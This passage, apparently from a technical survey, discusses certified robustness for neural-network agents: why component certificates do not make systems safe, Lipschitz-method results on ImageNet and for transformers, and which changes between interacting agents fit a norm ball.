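An agent that abstains still has to do something, such as stop, follow a simple fallback rule or ask a person, and its neighbours observe what it does. A car that stops whenever its certificate fails may be safe by itself but create a larger disturbance for the car behind it. CARRL, described earlier, avoids abstaining by choosing the action with the best guaranteed value, even if no action is certified to be best.

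### From a robust network to a safe system

Mangal and colleagues admit that few deployed systems use certificates. Cullen and colleagues blame immature research code and too few comparisons of memory use, speed and performance on realistic data for users to choose a method. They recommend following the example of OpenDP, a shared library for privacy methods whose contributors check both code and proofs. The bugs that Tobler and colleagues found in a widely used certifier support this advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) likewise argues that researchers should verify the programs that actually run instead of idealised descriptions of them.

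Speed is less of an obstacle for small networks than Mangal and colleagues suggest in their position paper. They consider linear relaxation and smoothing too slow to check each prediction and recommend Lipschitz bounds, which is reasonable advice for large image classifiers. But CARRL used linear relaxation to compute its bounds for a small policy in less than a millisecond, fast enough for many agents to use at every step.

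Certifying a component doesn't make the system around it safe. Mangal and colleagues call the link between the two relatively unexplored and offer indirect evidence for it. In studies of vehicles and other machines guided by cameras, more accurate vision models allowed stronger proofs of safety for the whole system. Networks trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate at inputs where they were locally robust. These findings suggest that robustness could improve safety, but neither shows that adding certificates did so. In systems with several agents, it is also a problem that guarantees for single decisions combine only under strict conditions.

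### The forecast for Lipschitz methods

Mangal and colleagues predicted in 2023 that Lipschitz methods would keep improving. The best verified robust accuracy on standard tests such as CIFAR-10 had risen by more than half within a few years, and certification had just become possible on ImageNet. The table shows later ImageNet results for changes of ℓ2 size 36/255. Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the position paper, collected the figures. The last column is the second accuracy divided by the first.

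| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Verified robust accuracy (%) | Share of correct answers certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 77 |
| LiResNet++, 2024 | 83 million | 49.0 | 38.3 | 78 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 78 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 72 |

The forecast was right about the direction, but nearly all of the gain came from better accuracy on unaltered images. The share of correct answers that could be certified did not rise. At the larger radius of 1, it fell from 76 percent for LiResNet to 55 percent for LipNeXt, although verified robust accuracy increased.

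Larger models may still help. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, widening LipNeXt until it had sixteen times as many weights raised its verified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Making it four times as deep added less than one percentage point. Lipschitz methods lead among those whose guarantees hold with certainty, but randomised smoothing still certifies at least twice as many ImageNet images at radius 1.

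The paper also suggested that transformers with a known Lipschitz constant might one day provide security guarantees for language models, but this has worked less well. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports the first serious attempts to train such models. With a Lipschitz constant below 10, a transformer with 145 million weights predicted 21 percent of tokens in internet text correctly. An ordinary model predicted 39.4 percent correctly, and to match it the researchers had to let the bound grow to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate requires a proven bound.

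In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that this research can be carried over to language models. They agree with Mangal and colleagues that norm-bounded robustness is necessary but not sufficient for image classifiers, and add that it remains largely unsolved after a decade. Limiting the change makes sense for images because a picture altered enough shows something else. But a chatbot should never give dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt, so it doesn't matter how close the prompt is to some original.

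That argument is convincing for attacks on safety training, but it applies less to interacting agents. The concern with agents is that two nearly equivalent messages lead to different actions, so a notion of closeness is still useful, but we lack a good way to measure it.

### Which traces of interaction fit a norm ball

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. The table compares it with the changes that agents cause in one another's inputs and with sensor error, which affects how an agent sees its neighbours.

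| Change in the agent's input | Natural measure of size | Fit with a norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a sensor reading | Size of the error | Good, if the error has a known limit |
| Small movement by a neighbour | Distance moved | Good, but the right action may change |
| Different number in a message of fixed form | Difference between the numbers | Good, but the right action may change |
| Different choice from a list of messages | None | Poor |
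| Reworded message | Number of edits, or distance between embeddings | Poor |
| New entry in shared memory | Number of entries | Poor |
| Changed strategy | None for a single input | Poor |

Sensor error fits best because there is a true value behind the reading, and the agent should act as if it had seen that value. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives sensor noise as one reason to certify networks. Certification may still not cover all the readings an agent gets. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) tested a flight controller's robustness only around its training points, because of limits in the verification tool. A drone in flight will get readings that are not close to any of those points.

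When a neighbouring agent moves, the observation changes because the world has changed. The movement may be small enough for a certificate to cover, but the theorem about accuracy under attack assumes that the right answer stays the same. A certificate that the agent will keep going left is therefore worrying if the neighbour is now in the way, even though it would be reassuring if the neighbour had only drifted slightly and left the path clear.

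Certifiers can also use the fact that a neighbour controls only a small part of the input. In *Simple Spread*, one neighbour's position accounts for two of the eighteen input numbers, but an ordinary ℓ∞ certificate also covers changes to the other sixteen, which this neighbour can't cause by moving. In a weighted sum with weights of equal size, changing only the neighbour's two numbers by up to ε can shift the score at most one ninth as much as changing all eighteen can. A certificate limited to those two numbers could therefore cover movements nine times as large.

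Norm bounds suit numerical messages, such as a reported speed or price, if both agents understand the numbers in the same way. Agents that learn their own code may exchange lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Darius and colleagues warn that such codes are vulnerable to even minor changes in the task, the environment or the team. Two messages could be close under every norm and still mean quite different things.

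For text, the usual alternative is Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents the first method for training text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this distance. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it works for convolutional classifiers, so it doesn't cover the transformers that most language model agents use.

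Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a message's meaning changes. It takes ten character edits to turn "position: 0.4" into "my position is now 0.4", which means the same thing, but only one to turn "the door is now open" into "the door is not open", which means the opposite. A certificate for one edit would require the agent to treat the two door messages alike, but would not cover the harmless rewording of the position message.

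The theorem about accuracy under attack covers situations where every input lies within ε of a natural one. It does not cover a neighbour whose new strategy produces inputs far from any natural one, as a new strategy can and as the fallen blocker did in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues. Increasing ε enough to include such inputs would usually make certification impossible, and would require the agent to ignore the blocker altogether.

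In such cases it makes more sense to certify an outcome, such as never colliding, over all the positions a neighbour could take. This doesn't require measuring how unusual the neighbour's behaviour is, and it lets the agent respond. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a new version of the standard language for writing queries to verification tools, can express a wider range of these properties than the previous version. Someone still has to define the outcome, which is easier for a collision than for a misleading message.
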